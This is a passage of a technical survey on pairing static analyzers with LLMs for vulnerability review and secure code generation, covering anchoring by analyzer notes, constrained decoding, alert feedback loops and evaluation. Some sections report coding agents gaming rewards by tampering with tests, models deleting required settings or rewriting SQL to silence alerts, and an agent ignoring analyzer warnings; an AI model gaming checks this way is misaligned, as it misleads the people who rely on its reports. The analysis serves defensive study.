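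The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, then wrote down their prediction before running the other seven. The mean asymmetry for those seven was +0.16 (95% CI +0.10 to +0.24), and it was positive for all but Kimi K2.6, which flagged so much of the code that neither kind of note had an effect.

This result qualifies an earlier finding by Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), who told eight LLMs in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that a previous analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. All eight were susceptible to this anchoring, with an average effect of 23.5%. The kinds of context they tried made models more or less willing to flag code, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Unlike a bare verdict, a note about line 12 gives a model something specific to check. Liu and Gao found that models are much more likely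 to make that check when the note is a warning.

The drop in detection may also come from losing a correct warning, which the false assurance replaces in the gpac example. When the researchers deleted every assurance from the prompts, true or false, deepseek-chat's accuracy on those functions didn't recover, so the missing warning may explain a good part of the drop. In practice, false assurances and missing warnings often occur together, because an analyzer that wrongly detects a check won't report it as missing.

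### Telling the model to be careful

Liu and Gao tested four prompting strategies. The best on the main set rewrote each assurance as a claim to verify, and it raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On 192 new pairs, the gain shrank to 7 points, from 38% to 45%, and was no longer significant. The first result exaggerated the benefit because they had chosen the best prompt on the same functions they used to score it.

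Printing the cited source line beside each note didn't help either. Even when `return -1;` appeared next to a note about a check on `pps_id`, the model could fail to use the contradiction.

A separate verification step worked better. One LLM call checks every note against the code, and a second does the audit. The second prompt includes the confirmed notes, marks the unclear ones, and lists the refuted ones as contradicted by the code. Liu and Gao chose this method on a development set, fixed their hypotheses, and then ran it once on 300 unseen pairs. For deepseek-chat, accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss under true notes. For qwen-plus, accuracy under false assurances rose from 78% to 84% and detection under true notes fell by 5 points, but both changes could be due to chance.

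Listing the refuted notes gained 13 points on the development set, compared with 6 for silently removing them. That makes sense if the missing warning is part of the problem, because "the code contradicts the claim that `pps_id >= 0`" is itself a correct warning.

The verification step often rejects true warnings. When asked to check individual notes, deepseek-chat refuted 45% of the true warnings. It did better on assurances, refuting 76% of the false ones and only 2% of the true ones. An LLM can therefore help screen an analyzer's assurances, but its rejection of a warning is poor evidence that the code is safe. GPT-5.5 also dismissed four real bugs in the EVIDENT experiment by Li and colleagues, even though it had the sound analyzer's results.

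It is unclear how far these results generalize. Liu and Gao constructed the false notes, and reading the function was enough to refute them. A production analyzer's mistake may depend on an alias or another file, which would make it harder to catch. The study covers isolated C and C++ functions, at most 150 lines long in most of the sets. Nine of the eleven configurations ran without reasoning, and none of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Results also varied between samples. For example, qwen-plus seemed unaffected by false assurances in the main set but lost 11 points on the test set.

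### Why OpenAI starts without a report

Codex Security is OpenAI's agent for finding vulnerabilities in a repository. It doesn't begin with the output of a static application security testing (SAST) tool, the industry's name for a static analyzer that looks for security flaws. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives three reasons:

- A list of findings shows where a tool has already looked. An agent that starts there may spend too much effort on the same code and miss other kinds of flaw.
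- Findings contain assumptions about which checks work and which data to trust. If these are wrong, the agent inherits them, and its task shrinks from investigating the code to confirming or dismissing a finding.
- When an agent starts with another tool's findings, it becomes hard to measure what the agent discovered itself.

OpenAI's main example is a web application that validates an address before decoding it. A simple version in Python might look like this:

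```python
url = payload["redirect_url"]
if not re.match(r"/[^/]", url):
    raise BadRequest()
return redirect(unquote(url))
```

The pattern requires a slash followed by a character other than a slash. This is meant to allow pages on the same site, such as `/account`, and to block `//evil.example`, which a browser would treat as another site. But a visitor can send `/%2Fevil.example`, which passes because its second character is `%`. The function `unquote` then turns `%2F` into a slash, and the application redirects the visitor to `//evil.example`.

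An analyzer can trace untrusted input through a check and a decoding step to a redirect, and show that the check dominates the redirect and that only matching values get past it. If its rules treat the check as a sanitizer, it reports nothing. If they don't, it flags this code, but it also flags a repaired version that decodes first and checks afterward. Neither result shows whether the property established by the check still holds after decoding. OpenAI cites a real case, CVE-2024-29041, in which malformed addresses could get past common allowlists in the web framework Express.

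The example also shows a gap in the Liu and Gao study. The note "`url` matches the pattern on every path to the redirect" would be true here but could still lead a model to the wrong verdict.

Codex Security uses rule-based tools later in the process. It can extract a few lines around a check and write a small fuzzer, a program that tries many inputs. It can also use a constraint solver or run an attack in a sandbox. OpenAI still considers SAST tools very important for enforcing coding standards, catching straightforward flows from source to sink, and detecting known patterns at scale. It also accepts that existing findings can help with narrow, known types of bug.

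The post offers no measurements for its three reasons. The Liu and Gao results only partly support the second reason, since models usually did check explicit warnings. The greater risk with a SAST report may be that a model will assume any code the report doesn't mention is safe.

### The case for showing the model where to look

According to *3.5x more true positives* (2026), from the company that makes Semgrep, a model searching a repository alone can overlook up to 90% of its endpoints, the places where a web application accepts requests. The company's product Multimodal uses program analysis to list the endpoints and dangerous operations, then has the LLM examine them one at a time and decide whether each is exploitable.

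Multimodal had a recall of 43.5%, compared with 12.6% for a carefully written prompt, with both using Claude Opus 4.8. Precision was similar, at 69.4% and 71.4%. Multimodal also cost less per real vulnerability, $0.62 against $0.77, because the model didn't have to search for a starting point. An earlier comparison found a seven- to eightfold gap, which narrowed after Semgrep improved the competing prompt.

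In August, Semgrep (2026) compared Multimodal with Codex Security and with Claude Security using Anthropic's Mythos model. The test covered one form of broken access control, like the bug that let any user delete another user's access token. OpenAI's post gives authorization gaps as an example of what tracing data from source to sink can miss. Multimodal found 59.9% of the known flaws, Claude Security 13.9% and Codex Security 11.3%. Claude Security had higher precision than Multimodal, at 80.1% against 57.5%.

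Semgrep ran both tests and sells the winning product, so independent evidence matters. Some comes from SAILOR, the system that pairs LLM-written harnesses with symbolic execution. *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* compares several ways of using CodeQL's findings on ten C and C++ projects, counting only crashes inside the unmodified project.

| Approach | Model | What the model gets from CodeQL | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
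|---|---|---|---|
| LLM reads each file | GPT-5 | Nothing | 5 |
| LLM judges the findings for each file | GPT-5 | Raw findings | 2 |
| Agent with access to the whole project | Claude Opus 4.6 | Nothing | 12 |
| SAILOR without CodeQL | GPT-5 | Nothing | 31 |
| SAILOR | GPT-5 | One location per task, with the condition to test | 379 |

Adding raw findings to the prompt didn't help, but turning each finding into a separate target and testing it with symbolic execution and a replay helped a great deal. Part of that gain probably comes from extra time, since SAILOR could spend ten minutes on each of 87,385 targets, while the version without CodeQL had ten minutes for each source file. Wrong findings did little damage in this design because a false target failed to produce a crash.

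Results on the XML library libxml2 also suggest the narrowing that OpenAI warns about. SAILOR confirmed 20 vulnerabilities there without CodeQL and only 11 with it. The free-roaming agent also found five vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, where SAILOR found none, but SAILOR failed there because its harnesses didn't compile.

Semgrep and OpenAI thus disagree less than they first appear to. Semgrep's results support giving the model a thorough list of places to examine. OpenAI objects mainly to starting with another tool's conclusions, and neither Semgrep's tests nor SAILOR's show that those conclusions help.

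### When the check repeats the prompt

OpenAI's third reason, that it is hard to measure what the agent found itself, also applies to checking. secSemScan, a system from October 2026, shows how an analyzer can stop being an outside check. In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) trained small models to explain vulnerabilities in a fixed format that names the relevant lines, gives a CWE number and ends with a verdict. The design then calls for a new Semgrep run to check the lines the model named.

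After training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy on 355 test records rose from 4.8% to 96.6%. But every prompt in the test contained the correct verdict, the CWE and the available evidence, including the analyzer's trace where there was one. The trained model's 12 errors were all answers with no verdict. Before training, the model gave a verdict in only 150 of 355 answers, usually in the wrong format, but 148 of those verdicts were correct. The test therefore measures whether a model can repeat supplied evidence in the required format, and Akhond and colleagues state that it doesn't measure detection.

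The dataset has 335 "safe" records in the group whose labels depend on Semgrep. Of these, 306 have the same code as a "vulnerable" record and differ only in that their prompts leave out the trace. No detector could tell the two apart from the code alone, and rerunning Semgrep would give the same result for both.

The planned check has a related flaw because it uses the same Semgrep rules that produced the traces. Suppose the search handler's query contained only `limit`, which is harmless once `int()` has converted it. A rule that doesn't list `int()` as a sanitizer would still report a flow from line 3 through line 8 to line 10. If the prompt contains this trace, the model will probably name those lines. Semgrep will report the same lines again, and the check will confirm a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

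Suppose an analyzer raises 100 alerts, 60 of them real. An LLM that judges the code independently might accept 90% of the real alerts and 25% of the false ones. That leaves 54 real alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 84%. An LLM that repeats the analyzer's findings accepts all 100 alerts, so it agrees with the analyzer completely, but precision stays at 60%.

Comparing the explanation with the trace can still show whether the model copied the evidence accurately. Qwen's explanations cited 70 of the 80 lines in Semgrep's traces and no other lines. But accurate copying doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. One output quoted its evidence and gave the right CWE, but said a variable was assigned to itself and never explained the flaw.

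Akhond and colleagues also tested the model on five vulnerable Linux functions for which Semgrep reported nothing. The model flagged all five with the correct CWE. The official fixes, which the model hadn't seen, are the independent evidence for its answers. The test included no repaired functions, so it doesn't measure how often the model would flag safe code.

### Rules for presenting tool output

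- Give the model locations before conclusions. "Examine the call to `cursor.execute` on line 10" directs attention without supplying the answer, unlike "SQL injection on line 10".
- Have the model audit the code without the analyzer's notes first, and save that answer. On the development set of Liu and Gao, this was the only order that made true notes useful, with a gain of 5 points, though they didn't repeat the test on unseen pairs. The saved answer also remains a separate prediction that the analyzer can check.
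- Check assurances before the model relies on them. A script can test whether line 12 contains a comparison with `pps_id`, and a sound analyzer can test harder claims. If neither is possible, use a separate LLM call and show the refuted assurances as refuted. Removing all assurances is too blunt, since it cost deepseek-chat 10 points of recall when the notes were true.
- State exactly what each check establishes. "The pattern accepts `url` before decoding" is more useful than "`url` is validated".
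- List what the analyzer didn't cover, such as files it couldn't parse, calls it skipped and weaknesses for which it has no rule. Avoid summaries such as "no problems found", which can anchor the model.
- As in triage, keep the alerts that the model rejects on record. In April, Semgrep (2026) reported that Claude had committed two significant vulnerabilities to the company's own code and ignored the analyzer's warnings about them.
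- Confirm the final verdict with evidence that wasn't in the prompt, such as a working attack or a second analyzer with different rules. If the only support comes from the tool that supplied the notes, the model's verdict is still undecided.

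## Checking generated code and sending the findings back

When a model writes new code, a tool can check it at three points. During generation, the tool can reject a token or a line as soon as it appears. After generation, it can accept the program, block it or return it for repair. During training, the tool's alerts can lower the score the model learns from. In each case the code changes in response to the tool, and a change can remove an alert without removing the flaw.

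### Rejecting tokens that break a type rule

An LLM writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the software running the model samples one of them. Constrained decoding adds a check to this step. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, used it to enforce the type rules of TypeScript:

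1. Sample a token and add it to the unfinished program.
2. Test whether any continuation could turn the result into a complete program that type checks.
3. If one could, keep the token. Otherwise set its probability to zero and sample again.

An ordinary type checker can't do step 2 because it expects a finished program. Mündler and colleagues wrote a parser that also tracks which variables exist, what types they have and what type has to come next. In one example, CodeLlama 34B had written this much:

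```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

Here `num` is a number, but `parseInt` needs a string. The table shows five ways to continue.

| Next text | Syntax rules | Type rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Reject | Reject | The call isn't finished |
| `ber` | Accept | Reject | No variable is called `number` |
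| `()` | Accept | Reject | `num` isn't a function |
| `, 10)` | Accept | Reject | `num` has the wrong type |
| `.toString()` | Accept | Accept | The result is a string |

To accept the last option, the parser searches for operations that turn a number into a string. It finds that numbers have a `toString` method, which returns a string. Without constraints, CodeLlama generated `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With that option blocked, it generated `.toString()` and finished the program correctly.

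Type rules cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Perfect syntax checking would have cut it by only 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests improved much less, for example from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

However, the setup favored the method because the constraints could not spoil a program that already compiled. The parser covers only part of TypeScript, so the researchers kept every program that compiled without constraints and used constraints only to regenerate the rest.

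### What happens when the rules are incomplete

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same parser to every program, and the benefit disappeared. With Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, 82.3% of unconstrained programs passed their tests, compared with 72.3% of constrained ones. Across six models and three sampling settings, constraints never significantly increased the share of correct programs.

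Problems arise when the parser doesn't support valid code, such as a call to a function defined further down the file. In one task, the model had to count even and odd palindromes, and it began to call `isPalindrome`, which it would normally define afterward. The parser had no definition for that function, so it blocked the name partway through. The model had already written `is`, so it finished the word as `isNaN`, a built-in test for invalid numbers. The program passed the type checker but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time.

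The parser would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. A false alarm during generation forces the model to write something else, whereas one from an ordinary analyzer wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

Biagiola and colleagues also tested TOML, a small configuration-file language whose grammar a tool can cover completely. With the complete grammar, the share of files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B. It stayed at 62.5% for the much larger Qwen3-Coder-Next, which made almost no syntax errors even without the grammar. When the researchers removed one harmless option from the grammar, the space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's share fell from 62.5% to 1.9%.

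It therefore makes sense to let the model write freely, run the full compiler, and use constraints only on programs that fail, as Mündler and colleagues did. Constrained decoding also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

### Functions that don't exist

Generated code can call a function that no library contains, or pass a function an argument it doesn't accept. These calls are syntactically valid, so checking the grammar alone doesn't catch them. A tool can catch many of these errors by looking up each name.

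Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, do this for Python. Suppose a model writes `pd.read_exel("data.csv")`. The tool parses the code into a syntax tree and uses the import statement to identify `pd` as the data library pandas. It imports the installed version of pandas, lists its public functions and finds no `read_exel`. It then replaces the name with the closest match. Another rule checks the function against the file's extension, since a `.csv` file should be read with `read_csv`.

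The researchers tested the tool on 200 snippets, 161 of them with errors of this kind. It found 141 of the errors and raised no false alarms on the 39 correct snippets, though with so few correct snippets, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 7%. The tool correctly repaired 124 of the 141 snippets it flagged. The other 17 repairs failed, often because the tool fixed only the spelling. For example, it changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` where the task called for `np.mean`. The original line would have crashed and revealed the mistake, but the respelled line can run and return the wrong result.

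Looking up a method is harder than looking up a function because the tool must determine which type of object the method belongs to. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) studied code that LLMs had updated to use newer Android functions. In one example, the LLM calls `setStreamType` on an `AudioAttributes.Builder` object, which has no such method. Their tool reads a chain of calls from left to right. It looks up the first object's type in the official Android specification, checks that the type has the next method, and uses that method's return type to check the following call. The chain is broken if another call follows a method that returns nothing.

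Every problem the checker reported was real, and it found 73% of the cases with invented names in Qwen2.5's code and 90% in Codestral's. GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, had a precision of 67% on Qwen2.5's code and 50% on Codestral's. The test covered only 51 updates per model, but the result makes sense, since a lookup table is enough to check whether a name is in the specification.

Results are more mixed for code that models write in response to ordinary requests. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested six LLMs on three sets of Python tasks that need libraries. The models used nonexistent library features in 8% to 40% of their answers. The type checkers Mypy and Pyright found between 14% and 85% of these errors, depending on the model, the tasks and the tool. A grammar built from library documentation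 found only 6% to 20%.

In a hand-checked sample from one set of tasks, the type checkers flagged 57% of the errors, but only 38% for the right reason. Miranda-Pena and colleagues judged that static methods could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of the errors, depending on the tasks. Detecting the rest requires facts that appear neither in the code nor in the library's type information. For instance, NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional array, but its declared types don't specify dimensions, so a list of pairs passes the type check.

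Finding these errors also did little to help fix them. The researchers had another LLM, o3-mini, repair the programs that failed. On one set of tasks, 47.7% of GPT-4's original programs were correct. Repair raised this to 48.7% with Pyright's report and 49.3% without any analyzer.

### Comment and Steering: alerts while the model writes

A security alert can interrupt the model and have it rewrite the flagged part, instead of blocking a token. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues test two ways of doing this, neither of which needs access to token probabilities. In both, a control program runs Semgrep each time the model completes a line, if the code so far parses.

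Comment puts the warning in the code:

1. The model writes a short comment before each block, beginning "We will now", to describe what comes next.
2. When Semgrep raises an alert, the control program deletes everything after the last such comment before the flagged line.
3. It inserts a new comment, "I will avoid this issue", followed by Semgrep's message.
4. The model continues from there.

Steering leaves the code alone and changes the prompt:

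1. When Semgrep raises an alert, the control program deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
2. It adds the alert to the end of the user's message, with the rule's name, its CWE number and a recommendation. GPT-5.2 had written one recommendation for each rule before the experiment.
3. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
4. If the same alert returns, the model starts again from the beginning, because an early choice, such as which package to import, may be causing it.
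5. After five interruptions, or if a round would repeat an earlier one, the model finishes the program with the analyzer switched off.

Lunghi and colleagues compared these methods with three that revise a finished program. In FDSP, the LLM describes Bandit's report, proposes several fixes and tries each until Bandit reports no issues. They also ran a version of FDSP with Semgrep. In PromSec, a neural network alters a graph of the code and an LLM rewrites the program to match, while Bandit only scores the result. In Self-Refine, the LLM criticizes and revises its own program without an analyzer, which shows how much improvement comes from trying again.

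They ran everything on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with three sets of Python tasks. Each set has its own oracle, so the analyzers that guide the model don't also grade it:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, with separate tests for function and security. Analyzers seldom raise alerts on its solutions.
- BaxBench has 84 web server tasks. The oracle runs each server and attacks it.
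- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because analyzers do raise alerts on their solutions. An LLM judges whether each program works and whether it is secure.

The RiskyPy judge is the weakest of these oracles because its verdicts are themselves neural code predictions. Two experts labeled 50 programs to test it and agreed with each other on only 33. The judge's verdicts matched the experts' labels on 85% of those 33 programs and matched each expert's labels on just under three quarters of all 50. Since experts disagree this much about security labels for short programs, small differences on RiskyPy mean little.

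### What the independent oracles showed

The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the best case for these methods. Tokens are relative to writing the program once.

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure | Works and has no alerts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9× |
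| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 88.6% | 61.6% | 58.4% | 8.5× |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

Steering raised the share of programs that work and are secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Self-Refine reached 63.5% without an analyzer, so most of the improvement may come from giving the model another chance to address security. Steering's clearer advantage is that it used less than a tenth as many tokens as Self-Refine. It doesn't save as much time, because running Semgrep after every line made it take 9.6 times as long as writing the program once, slower than either version of FDSP.

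Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any method on any of the three sets. DeepSeek's gains on SecEvalPlus were small enough to be due to chance. Steering raised the combined share there from 31.4% to 34.8%. On BaxBench, Steering made DeepSeek significantly worse.

SecEvalPlus shows that analyzers may miss most insecure programs, leaving little to send back for repair. Depending on the model, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test. The analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs, so even perfect repairs of the flagged ones would have left more than 94% insecure. A likely reason, given in *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on locating security flaws in generated code, is that rules are good at finding dangerous code, but a missing check often leaves no pattern to match.

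Static analysis can also miss arithmetic flaws. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a constraint solver proved flaws in 90 AI-written programs, and CodeQL reported none of those flaws. CodeQL's overflow queries look for data flowing from an untrusted source or for known unsafe patterns, while the solver analyzed the arithmetic itself.

The opposite problem occurred on BaxBench, where an analyzer flagged something the task requires. Under the specification, the server must listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which lets it accept connections from other machines, because the tests run outside its container. One Semgrep rule flags this setting. Lunghi and colleagues examined the 83 cases in which Steering had forwarded this alert to the model and the program generated without guidance had worked. In 79 of them, the model removed the required setting, although the prompt instructed it to put the task first.

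A server that accepts only local connections fails its functional tests, but attacks can't reach it either. Under Steering, the share of DeepSeek's servers that an attack broke into fell from 32% to 22%, but the share of working servers also fell, from 66% to 48%. If an evaluation reported only successful attacks, the broken servers would look like a gain in security.

### Why alerts fall faster than flaws

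Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP were each compared with unguided code on RiskyPy using the three models, giving 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and that the judge rated secure rose significantly in only two, Steering and FDSP with Bandit, both with DeepSeek.

False alarms account for much of the difference. More than half of DeepSeek's unguided programs worked and were secure, but only 10% worked and had no alerts, so at least 42.5% were flagged despite being working and secure. Rewriting one of these programs to remove its alerts improves the alert count but not the program's security.

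Failed repairs add to the difference. If a rewrite breaks a secure working program that had an alert, the share of secure working programs falls, but the share of alert-free working programs stays the same because the program never counted toward it. With Qwen2.5-72B, Steering raised the share of secure programs from 42% to 57% but cut the share of working ones from 83% to 63%. The share that were both secure and working fell from 35% to 31%, while the share that worked and had no analyzer alerts rose from 19% to 44%.

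Sometimes the alert disappears and the program still isn't secure. This happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases on RiskyPy in which Semgrep had interrupted Steering. These figures are an upper limit for hidden flaws, since the remaining weakness may have nothing to do with the alert. But hiding one is easy. Suppose a rule flags SQL text joined to a variable with `+`, as on line 8 of the search handler. A model could write this instead:

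```python
q = "".join(["SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '", name, "' LIMIT ", str(limit)])
```

The rule no longer matches, but the injection still works. This is worse than having the alert, because nobody will be sent to look at that line.

### Alerts as a training signal

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earns a high reward. If alerts lower the reward, the model should learn to avoid the code that causes them. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use this formula:

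R = 0.6 × R_func + 0.4 × R_sec

R_sec is 1 if Bandit reports no issues and falls toward 0 as the number of reported issues grows. R_func gives partial credit: 0.2 if the program parses, 0.4 if it runs, 0.6 if it prints anything, and up to 1 as it passes more tests.

| Program | R_func | R_sec | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Runs and prints a wrong answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |
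| Passes every test, but alerts bring R_sec to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Passes every test and has no alerts | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A program that prints a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one with serious alerts. That ranking may be right if the alerts are real, but about half of the alerts on working programs in RiskyPy were false. A program that doesn't parse gets the full security score, because an analyzer produces no alerts for code it can't parse.

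The pilot experiment couldn't show whether the penalty works. Sijwali and Saha trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested each version on 20 problems. Between 15% and 60% of the outputs parsed, and the best version passed at least one test on one problem. Bandit reported no issues in any output, so R_sec was always 1 and couldn't distinguish the versions. A cruder count of suspicious patterns went up in the best version. They attribute the increase to longer programs, which is plausible, but it also shows that the code can change while the Bandit score stays constant.

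The closest evidence that a model can learn to satisfy a checker comes from type checking. Biagiola and colleagues trained two models on tasks where their programs usually failed the incomplete TypeScript parser, with a reward of 1 if the parser accepted the program and 0 otherwise. When Gemma 2 2B wrote HumanEval programs without constraints, the share that compiled rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, but the share that passed their tests fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The researchers attribute the drop to the reward, which favors well-typed programs whether or not they solve the task. Qwen2.5 32B's test pass rate stayed at about 82%, so this reward may be less likely to make a stronger model's programs less correct, at least in a short training run.

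Tests used as rewards have the same weakness, and the evidence for it is stronger. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes coding agents that passed tests by looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. In the team's experiments, 28.57% of attempts passed in such ways. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agents' actions, this fell to 0.56%, and the share of legitimate solutions rose from 40% to 61%. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that a single attempt by an attacking model found exploitable tests in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software repair problems.

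None of these experiments rewarded a model for avoiding security alerts and then measured its security with an independent oracle, so the size of the effect for alerts is unknown. It is unlikely to be zero, because models already remove alerts without improving security when the alert is only in the prompt, and training would repeat that pressure over thousands of programs.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) replaces the analyzer with a learned judge, a model trained to predict whether a snippet has a given CWE, and uses its predictions as the reward. Such a judge can cover flaws that no rule matches. But it learned its reasoning from GPT-4.1, and the code-generating model can learn to exploit its mistakes as easily as an analyzer's.

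### A procedure for generated code

The choice of rules matters most. Lunghi and colleagues used a set of 225 rules, but only 11 ever interrupted Steering, and results differed widely among those 11. The table counts the programs in which Steering solved the problem and the working programs it broke. In most of the other cases, the alert remained or the unguided program was already secure.

| What the rule flags | What a fix involves | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: solved / broken | Qwen2.5-72B: solved / broken |
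|---|---|---|---|
| Standard XML parser | Swapping in a safer parser | 30 / 2 of 99 | 9 / 6 of 99 |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | Restructuring the code | 21 / 0 of 33 | 2 / 23 of 63 |
| `pickle`, which can run code while loading data | Restructuring the code | 7 / 2 of 12 | 3 / 6 of 14 |
| Commands passed to a shell | Restructuring the code | 4 / 5 of 45 | 1 / 3 of 48 |
| Server open to other machines | Nothing, if the task requires it | 0 / 18 of 78 | 0 / 13 of 82 |

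A team that wants to send findings back to a model could proceed as follows.

1. Block code that fails a factual check. This includes code that doesn't parse, type errors, and functions or arguments missing from the installed version of a library. Treat a file that the analyzer couldn't read as a failure, never as a clean result. If the model names an unfamiliar package, a person should look at it before anyone installs it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues warn that attackers can publish malicious packages under names that models often invent.

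2. Send back only alerts with a small, unambiguous fix, such as replacing the XML parser. Add rules that need restructuring once the team has tried them with its own model and counted solved and broken programs, as in the table. Other alerts go to a person.

3. Compare each alert with the task before the model sees it. If the specification requires a server that other machines can reach, or a program that fetches addresses supplied by users, remove the matching alerts from the prompt. Telling the model to ignore them isn't enough, as the 79 deleted settings show. Keep those alerts for a human reviewer, though, because a required feature can still be dangerous and may need a safeguard elsewhere.

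4. Set a limit on repairs. Five rounds is the most that Lunghi and colleagues allowed. Stop earlier if the same alert returns after a fresh start, if a repair brings back an alert from a previous round, or if a test that used to pass now fails. Then keep the best version that passes its tests, with the alert attached, and hand it to a person. The latest version isn't necessarily the best, and the version with the fewest alerts may simply do less.

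5. Test the repaired program for function in conditions close to real use. A server that listens only locally works on a developer's machine and fails once the team deploys it.

6. Test the flaw itself with something other than the analyzer that raised the alert. The clearest evidence is an attack that succeeds on the old version and fails on the new one while ordinary requests still work. For the search handler, that means sending `' OR '1'='1` as the name and then searching for a real user. A second analyzer helps less if it has similar rules. Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns in these tasks, so a rewrite that gets past one will often get past the other.

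7. Read the change. Look for a deleted feature, a flagged operation moved into another file, or a comment that switches the analyzer off, such as Bandit's `# nosec`. Running the analyzer with such comments disabled catches the last of these automatically.

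## Measuring whether the check adds anything

Every check corrects some of a model's wrong verdicts and overturns some of its right ones. The number of alerts doesn't show which happens more often. On LLM-written code, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* found that analyzers' flags identified insecure programs barely better than chance. A team has to compare the combined system with the model alone and the tool alone, using correct labels that come from neither.

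### Setting up the comparison

1. Choose an oracle that doesn't depend on the tool, such as working attacks or expert labels. If CodeQL does the checking, CodeQL can't also supply the correct answers. Test the oracle too, by running it on code known to be unsafe. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes a path-traversal test that includes an unsafe program for this purpose. It also describes a file-deletion test that looks for an expected error message but never checks whether the protected file is still there.
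2. Run the model alone and the tool alone. Give the model as many attempts as it gets in the combined system, since a second attempt can help even without a tool. If it returns confidence scores, also try a stricter threshold that makes it flag as few items as the combination does.
3. Use the same items for every system and fix the hypotheses in advance, as Liu and Gao did for the final tests in *Trusting the Tool*.
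4. Count the errors fixed and the errors introduced separately. If a check fixes 12 errors and introduces 5, the net gain is 7, but a coin toss would give a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.
5. Keep the undecided items in the totals. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) tested learned detectors on 2,204 known vulnerabilities. One detector had a recall of 82% on the cases it could process, but no detector exceeded 22% on the full set.

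### An example with 1,000 functions

Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable. A model flags 40 of them, along with 190 safe functions. An analyzer then confirms 70% of the true flags and 15% of the false ones. Requiring both to flag a function leaves 28 real vulnerabilities and, on average, 28.5 false alarms.

The model labeled the other 770 functions safe, but 10 of them are vulnerable. The analyzer found 3 of those 10 and wrongly flagged 114 of the 760 that are actually safe.

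| Rule | Vulnerable functions flagged (of 50) | Safe functions flagged (of 950) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40 | 190 | 17.4% | 80% |
| Tool alone | 31 | 142.5 | 17.9% | 62% |
| Both must flag | 28 | 28.5 | 49.6% | 56% |
| Either may flag | 43 | 304 | 12.4% | 86% |

Neither the model nor the tool reaches 18% precision alone, yet their agreement is right about half the time. The reason is that the tool treats the model's true and false flags very differently:

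odds after the check = odds before × (share of true flags confirmed / share of false flags confirmed)

The odds start at 40 to 190. Multiplying them by the fraction, which is 0.70 / 0.15 or about 4.7, gives 28 to 28.5. A tool that confirmed flags at random would have a fraction of 1, so it would shorten the list without improving its precision.

Requiring both flags removes 161.5 false alarms but hides 12 vulnerabilities that the model had found, reducing total errors from 200 to 50.5. Answering "safe" for all 1,000 functions would produce only 50 errors, so accuracy is a poor measure when vulnerabilities are rare.

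Precision also depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If 500 of the 1,000 functions were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, the model alone would have a precision of 80%, and requiring both flags would raise it to 95%. Many benchmarks pair each vulnerable function with its repaired version, so their precision figures are far higher than a team would see on ordinary code.

### Choosing a rule

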